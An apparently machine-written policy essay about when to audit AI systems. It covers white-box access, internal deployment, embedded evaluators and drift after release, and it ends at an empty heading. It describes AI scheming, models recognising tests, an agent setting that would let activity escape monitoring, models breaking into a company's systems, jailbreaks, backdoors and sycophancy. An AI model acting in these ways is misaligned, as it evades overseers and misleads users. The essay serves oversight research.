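# When to audit AI systems: before deployment only, or white-box audits after deployment as well

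## What an AI audit is, what access it uses, and when a system counts as deployed

An AI audit is a structured check of an artificial intelligence system, or the company that develops it, against stated claims, standards or rules, and it ends in a reported result. It borrows from older kinds of audit, especially financial audits, in which an outsider examines a company's books and tells investors whether to believe them. An AI auditor examines software whose behaviour even its makers cannot fully predict, and which may keep changing after customers have it. The audit depends heavily on how much of the system the auditor can see and when the audit takes place. White-box access, the deepest kind, lets the auditor inspect the model's internal numbers. The debate over timing is about whether one audit before public release is enough, or whether auditors should also inspect the internals once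 people are using the system.

### Audits, evaluations and monitoring

Researchers define an AI audit slightly differently, mainly in how independent the auditor must be. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt et al., 2024) defines audits as structured evaluations of how well models and methods meet specific requirements, and leaves open who does the work. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed et al., 2024) requires that an audit be independent and serve accountability, so that someone can act on the result. Employees of the same company qualify as independent if they work apart from the team that built the system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) calls for a third party with deep access to non-public information. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) suggests that a product team's checks on its own product should be called "evaluation"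 or "assurance" instead. By that standard, much of the safety testing that AI companies publish alongside a new model is evaluation rather than auditing.

An evaluation is a test or a set of tests. Suppose a company states that its chatbot refuses 99% of requests for help with chemical weapons. Putting a thousand such requests to the chatbot and counting the refusals is an evaluation. Brundage and colleagues use the term "verification" for establishing whether a claim like the company's 99% is true. An auditor would use both, and would also check whether the test requests resembled the ones real users send and whether the company meets the safety standard it has signed up to. The auditor then has to report conclusions that outsiders can rely on.

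Monitoring is continuing observation of a system in use, for example by a program that scans conversations for signs of misuse. Developers mostly do this themselves, and it has no natural end and produces no verdict. Monitoring and auditing can overlap. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors combine periodic deep assessments with automated monitoring, because a correct audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. Monitoring records still become part of an audit only when somebody judges them against a standard.

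### What the auditor can see

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called *weights*, that are set during training. When a user types a sentence, the computer turns the words into numbers and combines them with the weights, layer after layer, until it produces an answer. The intermediate results, called *activations*, differ with every input, while the weights stay the same.

A *gradient* gives, for each number in the calculation, the direction and rate at which a chosen result would change if that number changed slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the model's weights. If L is the model's error on an example and w is one weight, training replaces w with w − η(∂L/∂w), where η is a small step size, and repeats this over an enormous number of examples. *Fine-tuning* trains a finished model further in the same way, on a much smaller set of examples. A developer might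 fine-tune a model to refuse certain requests, and an auditor might fine-tune it to stop refusing in order to see what it then produces.

Casper and colleagues sort access into levels, and the chemical-weapons chatbot shows how they differ. With *black-box access*, the auditor can send inputs and read outputs. The auditor can therefore ask the chatbot test questions and try known tricks for getting around its refusals, which the company's documents alone would not allow. But the auditor can't examine the product's parts separately, so if a request fails, the reply may not show whether the model declined it or a separate filter stopped it.

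*Grey-box access* adds some internal information, such as the probabilities from which the model draws each next word. Two refusals can look identical even if one was nearly certain and the other had about an even chance. An auditor with this access can tell them apart, and can use the probabilities to reword each new prompt so that a refusal becomes less likely.

*De facto white-box access* lets the auditor run any procedure on the weights, activations and gradients through an interface, without being able to copy the weights. The auditor can use gradients to estimate which changes to a request would most raise the chance of a harmful answer, instead of guessing at wordings. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, and a few harmful examples may be enough to show whether safety training removed an ability or only suppressed it.

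Full *white-box access* also lets the auditor copy the model's weights. In Casper and colleagues' comparison of techniques, this is the only difference from the level below. With a copy, the auditor can work without the developer's interface and compare an old version with a later one. The copy can stay on the developer's premises, and one arrangement they propose is a secure room there. The two levels are nearly equivalent for most audit work, and an argument for white-box audits is usually an argument for either level.

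*Outside-the-box access* covers information about the system, such as code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the results of the company's own tests, and is separate from this ladder. An auditor who has all the model's weights still can't reliably list what it was trained on. With the training data, the auditor can search for the test questions and find out whether a good score reflects memorization. Outside-the-box access isn't enough by itself either, because an auditor can't run a test on a document. Casper and colleagues conclude that rigorous audits need both this access and white-box access. Experiments are needed to measure how much more white-box methods find in practice.

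### From training to withdrawal

During training, a developer saves versions of the model's weights at intervals. Each of these *checkpoints* is a working model that may behave differently from the next. Outsiders have rarely seen models this early. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would let outside groups assess models during training. Constantin's *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (2026) notes that the company named no partner and set no terms of access. One reason to assess models this early is that risks are now emerging earlier, while developers are still building the systems, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026).

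The next stage is internal deployment, which Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. They point out that staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and that companies may allow an internal system to change experimental code or launch training runs. Customers don't get these versions or this level of access. Internal systems may also change more continuously than public ones, because no customer depends on a stable version, so there is no obvious day to audit them.

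Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object to the word "exclusively" in the definition of internal deployment. They count any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if the public can also use it. Their definition seems more useful for auditing, because under the narrower one internal deployment ends on the day of release, even though the company may keep running its own less restricted version indefinitely.

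A model is released when people outside the developer can use it, though sometimes only a vetted group can at first. The developer then updates the model by retraining it or changing the software around it, and eventually withdraws it. Many customers stop using the model well before then. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports, using figures from Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, that the half-life of a model in use is six weeks and that most traffic goes to models less than two months old. If an audit of a newly released model took three months, most of those customers would have replaced the model before the auditor reported.

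Brundage and colleagues count a system as deployed once anyone, inside or outside the company, can put it to direct, economically relevant use. By that definition, if staff start using a model in March and the public gets it in June, an audit in May takes place before public release but two months after deployment began. Official usage of "deploy" is also loose. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing internal deployment, found that in most cases the term could cover more than public release.

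The example is realistic. Anthropic has disclosed that its staff used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of development (cited by Charnock and colleagues). In September 2026, the head of OpenAI's coding product Codex wrote that the model Astra had been "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available", and that the productivity gain had moved some product plans forward by six months. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reproduces the post.

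Things can also go wrong in this period. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited staff use of a model trained for long-running tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access. An audit just before a public launch would have come after the model first did unwanted things in real work.

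Developers have started to treat internal deployment and external release as separate thresholds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different controls for each. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on a review before internal deployment. The simplest way to avoid ambiguity is to use "before deployment" to mean before external release, and to say "before internal deployment" when that is what is meant.

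### The model and the system around it

Besides the model's weights, a deployed system includes instructions that the developer places ahead of the user's words, filters on inputs and outputs, tools such as web search, and often a memory of earlier conversations. One model can be used in several such systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model in two configurations. Fable is open to general use, with safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has more permissive safeguards in those fields, and only vetted users get direct access to it. An audit of the weights alone would produce the same findings for both, even though what a member of the public could extract from them differs.

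Developers' own tests do not always cover the whole system either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes testing the model as an agent that carries out tasks on a computer, without the additional safeguards that apply in production. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. This result indicates how much protection remains if the safeguards fail, but it is not the refusal rate a customer would see.

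*Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato et al., 2023), a policy paper from a University of Tokyo study group, treats the trained model as the main component of an AI system but also includes databases, servers, cloud settings and devices in the scope of an audit. Its example is biometric authentication, where a poor camera can make a good model perform badly. These other components can change while the model's weights stay the same. White-box access to the model would not reveal such a change, so an auditor of a deployed system also needs outside-the-box information.

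### Words for timing, and where the question comes from

The three terms that Birhane and colleagues give for the timing of audits predate most of these complications. An audit is *ex ante* before deployment, *in media res* during repeated rounds of design and restricted redeployment, and *ex post* after widespread adoption. Internal deployment and release to a vetted group both fit best under *in media res*. The terms work well for a product that passes through each stage once, but an audit of a model that the public already uses while the developer retrains it for the next update is both *ex post* and *in media res*.

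Ema and colleagues handle this better by giving change its own phase. Their four phases are new development, functional change or additional development, operation, and disposal. A system in the second phase may go back through planning and testing before it returns to users. They expect this to happen often, because a model's accuracy declines as the data it receives drift away from its training data. AI companies' practice is to test before launch, but Ema and colleagues note that external audits of ordinary computer systems often take place after release, on the live system. In that tradition, an audit before release needs special justification. For AI, they suggest that auditors also look back at planning and testing where necessary.

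The argument in the other direction, that an audit before release is too little, comes from an appendix by Casper and colleagues, whose main text concerns access and hardly discusses timing. In that appendix, on other ways in which audits fall short, they call an audit narrow in scope if it happens only before deployment. They add that a "black cloud", a system whose components keep changing, is "even more difficult to evaluate than a black box". An auditor can repeat an earlier test on a black box and compare the answers, but a black cloud's earlier answers came from a different system.

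The remark is two sentences long, and no experiment or worked argument supports it. Combined with the paper's main thesis, it suggests that if outputs alone are weak evidence and the system keeps changing after release, perhaps auditors should examine the internals again. The appendix does not make that recommendation or say what a later audit should examine. A white-box auditor who inspects the weights could also miss changes to the system, because a developer can replace every filter and tool around a model without altering its weights.

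## Three views on when AI systems should be audited

Nearly everyone who writes about AI audits thinks outsiders should test a powerful model before the public gets it. They disagree about what else auditors should do. One view is that a single thorough audit before release, with ordinary monitoring afterwards, achieves most of what auditing can achieve. Another is that auditors should examine the model's internals again once people are using it. A third view, which gained many supporters in 2026, is that audits should not be planned around release, because a model can do serious harm while only its developer has it.

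### One thorough audit before release

The view that audits should stop at release is easier to find in what companies and governments do than in print, where hardly anyone argues for it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, observed that many developers' safety policies focus on testing before deployment, as did past work by outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute and METR itself. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) still described safety testing as depending on companies choosing to work with outside evaluators before deployment. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), from a company that tests models for hidden misbehaviour, noted the same month that such tests had "largely become standard practice", though two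 years earlier it was uncertain whether they would catch on.

The companies' written commitments to outside testing are loose. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the research organisation GovAI, quotes several of them. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies provide for external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI will work with third parties "when available and feasible". None of these commitments requires a company to arrange any outside audit, before or after release. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, considers outside assessments a complement to internal safety work, and particularly valuable for models near or past a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model could enable serious harm. Developers usually cross such a threshold by building a new model, so this reasoning better supports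 auditing each major model than repeatedly auditing the same one.

Current audits take place when this view recommends, but they are less thorough than it requires. Charnock and colleagues report that most outside evaluators have tested checkpoints through an interface, and Axios lists short testing windows among the evaluators' difficulties. The best argument for a single audit therefore supports a much deeper audit than most companies now allow.

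METR gives the clearest rationale for auditing AI systems only before deployment, although it does so to show where that rationale stops applying. Carmakers crash-test cars, toymakers check for choking hazards, and makers of medical devices run clinical trials. The main danger in each case is to the consumer, so it makes sense to test the product before consumers have it. METR accepts that the same approach makes sense for AI if most of the risk comes from malicious users or from mass adoption. That seems about right for a customer-service chatbot, for example.

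An auditor also has more leverage before release, because an unresolved finding can delay a launch the developer wants. Tests before release need the final or near-final checkpoint, so they hold up the launch, and Apollo Research calls this delay the biggest practical objection to them. But the delay also gives a company a reason to take an awkward finding seriously. At this stage the developer can still retrain the model. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out that developers must correct a deployed system quickly and while it is in use, which rules out retraining the whole model.

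An auditor's leverage depends on the terms of access. When companies grant access as a favour, one interviewee told Axios, "you have to stay on their good side". Such an auditor can't delay a release. The argument from leverage therefore supports an audit that the developer has to pass, or at least one whose results the auditor may publish, better than it supports today's voluntary arrangements.

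Some releases also cannot be undone. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and the developer cannot delete the copies. If an auditor discovers a year later that a little fine-tuning restores a dangerous ability that safety training had suppressed, the auditor can warn people, but the ability is still available to anyone who wants it. A white-box audit after release is easy because everyone has the weights, but it gives almost no control over the model. The argument is weaker for a model that stays on the developer's computers. METR notes that taking a model off a public interface would end its misuse by outsiders. Removal would not undo earlier misuse, however, and METR lists the mass spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction among the harms that testing before release can prevent.

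Then there is the fact that weights don't wear out. An inspector returns to a bridge because steel corrodes, but a file of numbers stays as it was. A little notation helps to show what follows from this. Let h(w, s, x) be the chance that a model with weights w, inside a surrounding system s of filters and tools, responds harmfully to an input x. Let D(x) be the share of real requests that take the form x. The rate of harmful responses in use is then

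R = Σₓ D(x) · h(w, s, x)

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. An audit before release tries to learn h. If w and s stay fixed afterwards, so does h, and an auditor who repeats the same tests will get the same results apart from chance variation. R can still change, because people may start asking for different things. But the developer sees those requests as they come in, and automated monitoring can follow them far more cheaply than an auditor could.

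The remaining arguments concern auditor capacity and security. Few organisations are qualified to do deep assessments, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators may have to take staff away from testing new models to do more of them. Suppose qualified auditors can do twelve deep audits a year in total, and developers release twelve important models in that time. Each repeat audit then leaves a new model unexamined. A repeat audit would be justified only if it were worth more than the first audit of a new model, which seems unlikely if the old model's weights haven't changed. Each time auditors access a model's internals, there is also some risk of a leak.

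This position is respectable, but its weakest part is its reliance on "ordinary monitoring". The developer does the monitoring, and outsiders mostly have to take its word that it works. Charnock and colleagues give an example from OpenAI, which had reported that less than 0.1% of traffic went unmonitored. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during cybersecurity tests. The monitors that read a model's written reasoning were not running on those tests. The coverage figure may well have been accurate, but it was a poor guide to whether anyone would notice a serious incident. Someone who relies on monitoring after release therefore needs a reason to trust it, and an audit of the model's weights before release doesn't provide one.

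### White-box audits before and after release

The case for repeating white-box audits after deployment draws on two papers. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need access to a model's internals, but say little about when. Vadlamani and colleagues, who argue that auditing must continue after release, offer little support for white-box access at that stage. Neither group defends the whole position, so its strength depends on how well the two arguments combine.

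Casper and colleagues start from the premise that a model has too many possible inputs for testers to try more than a tiny fraction. A black-box tester has to guess which ones matter, so ordinary test sets miss some failures. These include jailbreaks, which are wordings that get round a model's refusals, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that someone has planted in the model. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. White-box methods reduce the guesswork and make a good result more reassuring, because if an attacker who can see everything fails to break the model, an attacker who sees only its replies will probably fail too.

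All of this supports deep audits, whether before or after deployment. The paper addresses what happens after release mainly in its discussion of fine-tuning, which it recommends partly as a way to reveal risks from later modifications. If customers will be able to fine-tune the model, the auditor can do so first and see what happens. This is a good idea, but it supports auditing only before release at least as much as it supports auditing again afterwards, because the more of these risks an auditor can find before release, the fewer are left to find later.

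Vadlamani and colleagues doubt that auditors can simulate deployment well enough beforehand. They write that "many of the most consequential behaviors of AI systems only emerge after deployment". Incoming data drift, and people change their behaviour in response to the system, which then receives that new behaviour as input. People also use systems in ways nobody planned. The paper gives the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and that users had posting abuse within a day. Developers can also build systems to do well on the audit itself. The paper compares this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software reduced emissions when it detected an official test.

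A change in inputs can greatly increase a model's failure rate even if its weights stay the same. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 0.1% of dangerous requests in ordinary wording, and to 40% of those in some peculiar, undiscovered wording. An audit whose test set lacks the peculiar wording misses this existing weakness and measures a failure rate of 0.1%. After release, somebody discovers the wording and posts it online, and soon 5% of dangerous requests use it. The failure rate is now 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 40%, or about 2.1%, which is roughly twenty times what the audit found. In the notation above, D has changed while h has stayed the same.

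Both sides can use this example. Supporters of a single audit will say that a competent white-box search should have found the weakness before release, and that monitoring would reveal the new wording soon after it spread. Supporters of later audits will answer that millions of users test the possible inputs more thoroughly than any auditor, and that it would be foolish to ignore what they find.

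Vadlamani and colleagues propose treating auditing as a statistical problem. The auditor sets a limit for the system and repeatedly estimates whether the system is still within it, stating how uncertain each estimate is. One limit they mention is the four-fifths rule from American employment regulation, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Suppose a hiring system selects 50% of male applicants and 42% of female applicants when it goes live. The ratio is 0.84, so the system passes. A year later the applicants are different, and the rate for women is 38% while the rate for men is still 50%. The ratio is now 0.76, which is below the limit. But if the 38% comes from only 100 women, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 28% and 48%, which puts the ratio on either side of the limit, so the auditor couldn't justify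 reporting a plain "fail".

Such an audit needs a clear standard as well as data. Vadlamani and colleagues cite COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Its developer replied that a given score meant the same thing for both groups. ProPublica and the developer were measuring different kinds of fairness, and monthly audits would not have settled which kind the courts should want.

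The auditors in the hiring audit and the COMPAS dispute needed the system's decisions and some facts about the people concerned, but neither case required anyone to look at a model's weights. Vadlamani and colleagues seem to expect this to be the usual situation. In their table of typical access, internal teams have white-box access, trusted outside auditors have grey-box, and independent researchers have black-box. They also remark that growing secrecy makes black-box techniques more desirable. A good deal of the evidence for auditing after release therefore supports testing, which is cheaper and much less intrusive than a white-box audit.

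Repeating a white-box audit after deployment needs a further justification. The most obvious is that the developer has changed the weights, so the earlier audit examined a different model. Another is that people have learned to do more with the same weights. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests testing again after significant changes to a system, and after outside developments that let users draw new abilities out of it. Auditors' methods also improve, and a technique invented after the first audit may find a fault in unchanged weights that earlier methods missed.

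A white-box audit could also explain a failure found after deployment. When a deployed model does something alarming, auditors may not be able to tell from the transcript alone whether it was a one-off or part of a general tendency. Casper and colleagues list more precise debugging among the advantages of interpretability tools, which are methods for working out what a model's internal numbers represent. A second audit after such a failure would start with a specific question, and might be more productive than an open-ended search.

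Models' ability to recognise tests may be the best argument for a second audit after release. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that a model which can both deceive and tell a test from real use might look harmless to evaluators and behave differently afterwards. Apollo concludes that evaluators need deeper access, including white-box access. This applies primarily to audits before release, when the auditor might detect from the model's internals that it has recognised the test. But an auditor who returns after release also has records of real use, which earlier auditors lacked. The auditor could run the model on real conversations and test conversations and compare its activations. If they differed systematically in ways connected with honesty or caution, there would be less reason to trust the earlier test results. The comparison would require careful protection of users' privacy, and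 its value would be limited by the auditor's ability to interpret the activations.

### Scrutiny from training to public use

METR rejects the comparison with cars and toys, at least for the most powerful models. A car in the factory endangers hardly anyone outside it, but somebody may steal a powerful model before its release and use it to do harm. Employees may secretly misuse it. The model itself may pursue goals that nobody intended, and might sabotage research or copy its weights to computers the company doesn't control. A test shortly before public release comes too late to prevent harm already caused by internal use, and testing does little to prevent theft, whenever it is done. METR prefers comparisons with research on dangerous pathogens and with nuclear technology, where society demands precautions long before anyone has a product to sell.

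METR also argues that training is harder to reverse than release. A company can withdraw a model from its public interface and tell its staff to stop using it, but once the model is trained, somebody may steal the weights even if the company does no further training. This argument works well against the idea that a hosted model becomes dangerous on launch day. It works less well for a developer that intends to publish the weights, since release then gives outsiders weights they might otherwise never have obtained.

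In the same post, METR calls testing before release "likely a necessary measure", though insufficient alone. It says developers should, at a minimum, test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. Many of its other recommendations don't involve auditing: better forecasts of what the next model will be able to do, stronger security for the weights, and protection for whistleblowers. METR argues that measures other than pre-release testing get far less attention than they should.

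In January 2025 this was largely an argument about what might happen. By the following year its supporters could point to the Hugging Face break-in, which took place during internal testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argues that no test of the final checkpoint could have caught incidents of that sort, because they arose much earlier in development. The post gives three reasons why final tests are insufficient: some of the worst dangers may arise during internal deployment, many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model, and models may recognise the tests. The first reason would be decisive for a model that the company never releases, because an audit timed to its release would never happen. Apollo Research expects that some of the most advanced systems may be used only inside the company.

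The point about procedures most clearly separates this view from a demand for more white-box audits. Charnock and colleagues describe a flaw that a METR evaluator found while working inside Anthropic. An AI agent could have changed a single software setting to make its activity look as if it came from a different source, and most of that activity would probably have escaped monitoring. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of the company's systems. An auditor could not have found it by studying the model's weights, because it wasn't in them.

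Apollo Research's post of July 2026 makes a more technical argument for starting audits during training. It concerns *scheming*, which Apollo defines as an AI covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend while hiding its intentions or abilities from them. Apollo argues that an evaluator can find good evidence of scheming unless two conditions both hold. The model must be good enough at choosing when to misbehave that it does nothing flagrant while anyone is watching, and its reasoning must be too obscure for anyone to work out how it would act in other circumstances.

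Testing only the final checkpoint is safe if at least one of the conditions fails by the end of training. But suppose that halfway through training the model writes in its reasoning that it should please the grader to keep its own goals, and that by the end it no longer writes this. Training may have removed those goals or only the habit of writing about them, and the final checkpoint might look the same in either case. An auditor who had seen the halfway checkpoint would at least know that the model's reasoning had changed and that the change needed explaining.

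Apollo's researchers say they are "very uncertain" about this scenario, though they think it likely, and they argue that it would justify the practice even if it were merely plausible. They also concede that nobody has yet seen such a schemer outside experiments, so nobody can be sure how to test for one even with perfect access. There is evidence that relevant tendencies change during training. Charnock and colleagues cite a finding that OpenAI's o3 model mentioned being tested in 2% of cases at the start of one phase of training and in over 20% later on. But that tendency became more visible, while Apollo's argument needs one that becomes visible and then disappears while its cause remains. The argument is a reason to look at intermediate checkpoints, but it doesn't yet show that final ones are misleading.

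Apollo would also have auditors review the decisions a developer makes during training. When a model starts to cheat on its tasks, the developer may fix the faulty task, or add examples of better behaviour and continue training. Any one of these choices can be reasonable. But if the developer repeatedly responds to alarming reasoning by training on nicer-looking reasoning, the effect becomes hard to distinguish from training the model to conceal its thoughts. Auditors can't tell from the weights or the training data how often this has happened, so they need a record of what the developer saw and what it did next.

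Auditors can also examine a training run while it is in progress, so Apollo Research doesn't expect the work to delay releases. This makes audits easier for developers to accept. But an audit that doesn't delay a release also has less power to stop a developer, and it relies on someone inside the company choosing to act on its findings. To address this, Charnock and colleagues would have evaluators take serious or unresolved concerns to the board, or to a government body if the company's own governance fails.

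Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) turns the general position into four claims that a developer should be able to support. The claims are about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or control:

- training did not reward subversion;
- strong tests found no tendency towards it;
- the model never attempted it during internal deployment;
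- people would be able to detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

A conventional audit before release mainly helps check the claim about tests, though it might also help with the claim about detection. To check what happened in training and internal use, an auditor needs records from inside the company. OpenAI has agreed to a limited version of this access in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

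Charnock and colleagues propose *embedded assessment*, in which outside evaluators work inside the company with access like that of its employees. They think the assessments should be continuous, because monitoring, permissions and models inside a developer change all the time. Their precedents are industries that have inspectors on site. American slaughterhouses can't operate without a federal inspector present, each nuclear power plant has at least two resident inspectors, and bank examiners keep a permanent presence at the largest American banks. These precedents are as selective as the cars and toys. Regulators put resident inspectors in those industries after deciding that the operation itself was dangerous, but people dispute whether AI development is. The recent break-ins make the comparison more persuasive than it would have been in 2024.

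In a footnote, Charnock and colleagues say that evaluations before release remain important but "typically require only inference API access to the final checkpoint", which means that black-box access is usually enough. Stephen Casper, one of the paper's authors, also led "Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits". The two positions may be compatible, since the footnote describes what such tests typically require, and elsewhere Charnock and colleagues list white-box access to intermediate checkpoints among the things an evaluator of alignment could need. Still, they give no argument for the claim in the footnote, and it is in tension with Apollo's claim that white-box access is necessary when models recognise tests.

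If the footnote is right, it also weakens the case for white-box audits after release, because the released model is usually the final checkpoint. If outside access is enough to test that checkpoint before release, it is hard to see why an auditor would need the weights afterward, unless the developer has changed them or the auditor has a new method to try. Someone could consistently hold that auditors need deep access during training and to the company's internal systems at all times, but only outside access to the finished model.

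The view has influential supporters. In September 2026 more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, Casper and Miles Brundage. The signatories want every leading AI company to embed independent evaluators, with access equivalent to that of its highly privileged employees. They describe embedded evaluation as a complement to other outside scrutiny, not a replacement. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host such evaluators, but it is unclear how much difference this will make. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the scheme "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access, resources or influence over decisions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that OpenAI's first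 agreements fall short of its chief executive's promise.

The position is also less general than it can sound, because it was made for the handful of companies that train the most powerful models. A bank that buys access to another company's model has no training run or secret in-house version to inspect, but it can still refuse loans unfairly. Miriam Vogel, who heads EqualAI, told Axios that most people encounter AI through companies of this kind. For these companies, the changes after deployment that worry Vadlamani and colleagues matter more than anything that happened in training. Some of the disagreement about when to audit arises because people have different systems and harms in mind.

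### Four questions behind the dispute

All three views are compatible with testing before release. People's beliefs about the further steps depend mostly on four largely factual questions.

If the weights and everything around them stay fixed, an audit before release still describes the system that people are using. If the developer replaces a filter or adds a tool, s changes in the notation used earlier, and somebody should test the whole system again, though this alone is no reason to reopen the weights. If the developer retrains the model, w changes, and the earlier inspection of the internals may no longer apply. So it matters which kinds of change are common, as well as how much the system changes. For internal deployment, changes to permissions and monitoring matter too, and these may happen from week to week.

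*Do early tests predict later behaviour?* A system can behave in ways its auditors did not expect even if it has not changed since the audit. The test inputs may be unlike real users' requests, as in the example of the peculiar wording, or the model may recognise a test and behave differently. Better test inputs or a look at real traffic would help with the first problem but less with the second, where the case for white-box audits is stronger. If early tests predict later behaviour well, most of the argument for auditing again after release disappears.

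*Do the internals add information?* White-box access is worth its risks only if auditors can use it to learn about inputs nobody has tried, or about the causes of behaviour that tests have already found. A sceptic can accept that systems change and that early tests predict poorly, and still conclude that auditors should simply run more black-box tests after release. This fourth position is coherent, and the evidence from hiring systems and COMPAS fits it fairly well. Supporters of a second white-box audit therefore also have to show that it would reveal something the first could not.

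*Are there enough auditors for repeated audits, and can developers keep their secrets safe?* Even if the answers so far all favour deep and repeated audits, there may be too few qualified people to do them, and each session may expose secrets that a company has good reason to protect. A shortage of auditors would force a choice about which models to audit, which the general arguments don't settle. An auditor with one free month might have to choose between a model that the public has used since spring, one that goes on sale in six weeks, and one that only the developer's own staff can use so far.

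## Whether the system in use is still the system that was audited

Developers often change AI systems after release, mostly for ordinary reasons such as cost, speed or repeated complaints. How a change affects the findings of an earlier audit depends on whether it alters the model's weights, the system around them, or only what people know how to get the model to do.

### New weights under an old name

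OpenAI's update of GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, is the best-documented case of a retrained model going wrong. The update reached users on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes it as an attempt to improve the model's default personality. The new version was *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) that night, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

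OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release the sycophantic model. It had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Together the changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Results on the standard tests looked good, and the few users who tried the model early liked it. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

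An audit of GPT-4o at its first release in May 2024 couldn't have covered this version, because it didn't exist yet. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model in under a year, each involving new training. But the case is limited evidence for repeated white-box audits, because an auditor could have tested each update before its launch, as if it were a new model. OpenAI also lacked a test for sycophancy, which is visible in a model's answers and can be tested without access to the weights.

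Outsiders have measured this kind of drift since 2023, when *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou) compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's improved. GPT-4 also became less willing to answer sensitive questions. Chance explains little of this, because the study found that a single version gave a different answer to a repeated question at most 7% of the time, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

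Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had got worse. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor replied that a model can keep an ability and stop displaying it. The first version of the study had used 500 numbers, all prime. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version "composite", so neither was really checking for divisors. The 84% and 51% come from a later version of the study that included composites. A model that always gave the same answer would score about 50% on an even mix, so their explanation fits the June figure better than the March one.

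The distinction between ability and behaviour is still useful to an auditor. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model gets its abilities from an expensive first phase of training that developers don't repeat, and that cheap fine-tuning then brings out or suppresses those abilities. If so, a finding that a model can explain how to make a nerve agent should still hold after an update, but a finding that it refuses to do so may not. However, developers can now adjust particular skills in training too. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*, quotes an Anthropic spokesperson who wrote that the company had limited some of Claude Fable 5.2's AI research skills "in training". A developer that can weaken a chosen skill can presumably strengthen one too, so it would be unwise to assume that findings about abilities still hold after retraining.

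In a more recent study, *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had one model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas and graded ChatGPT's responses over 20 turns. They used OpenAI's API, which lets other programs send requests to a model. In mid-August 2025, GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much bad behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, as good behaviour, such as suggesting outside help. In early October, the same test, sent to the same model name, gave about the opposite ratio. A negative audit report from August would have been out of date by October. The comparison used only 14 opening prompts, and the researchers could not tell whether OpenAI had changed the weights or another part of the system.

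### Changes around the weights

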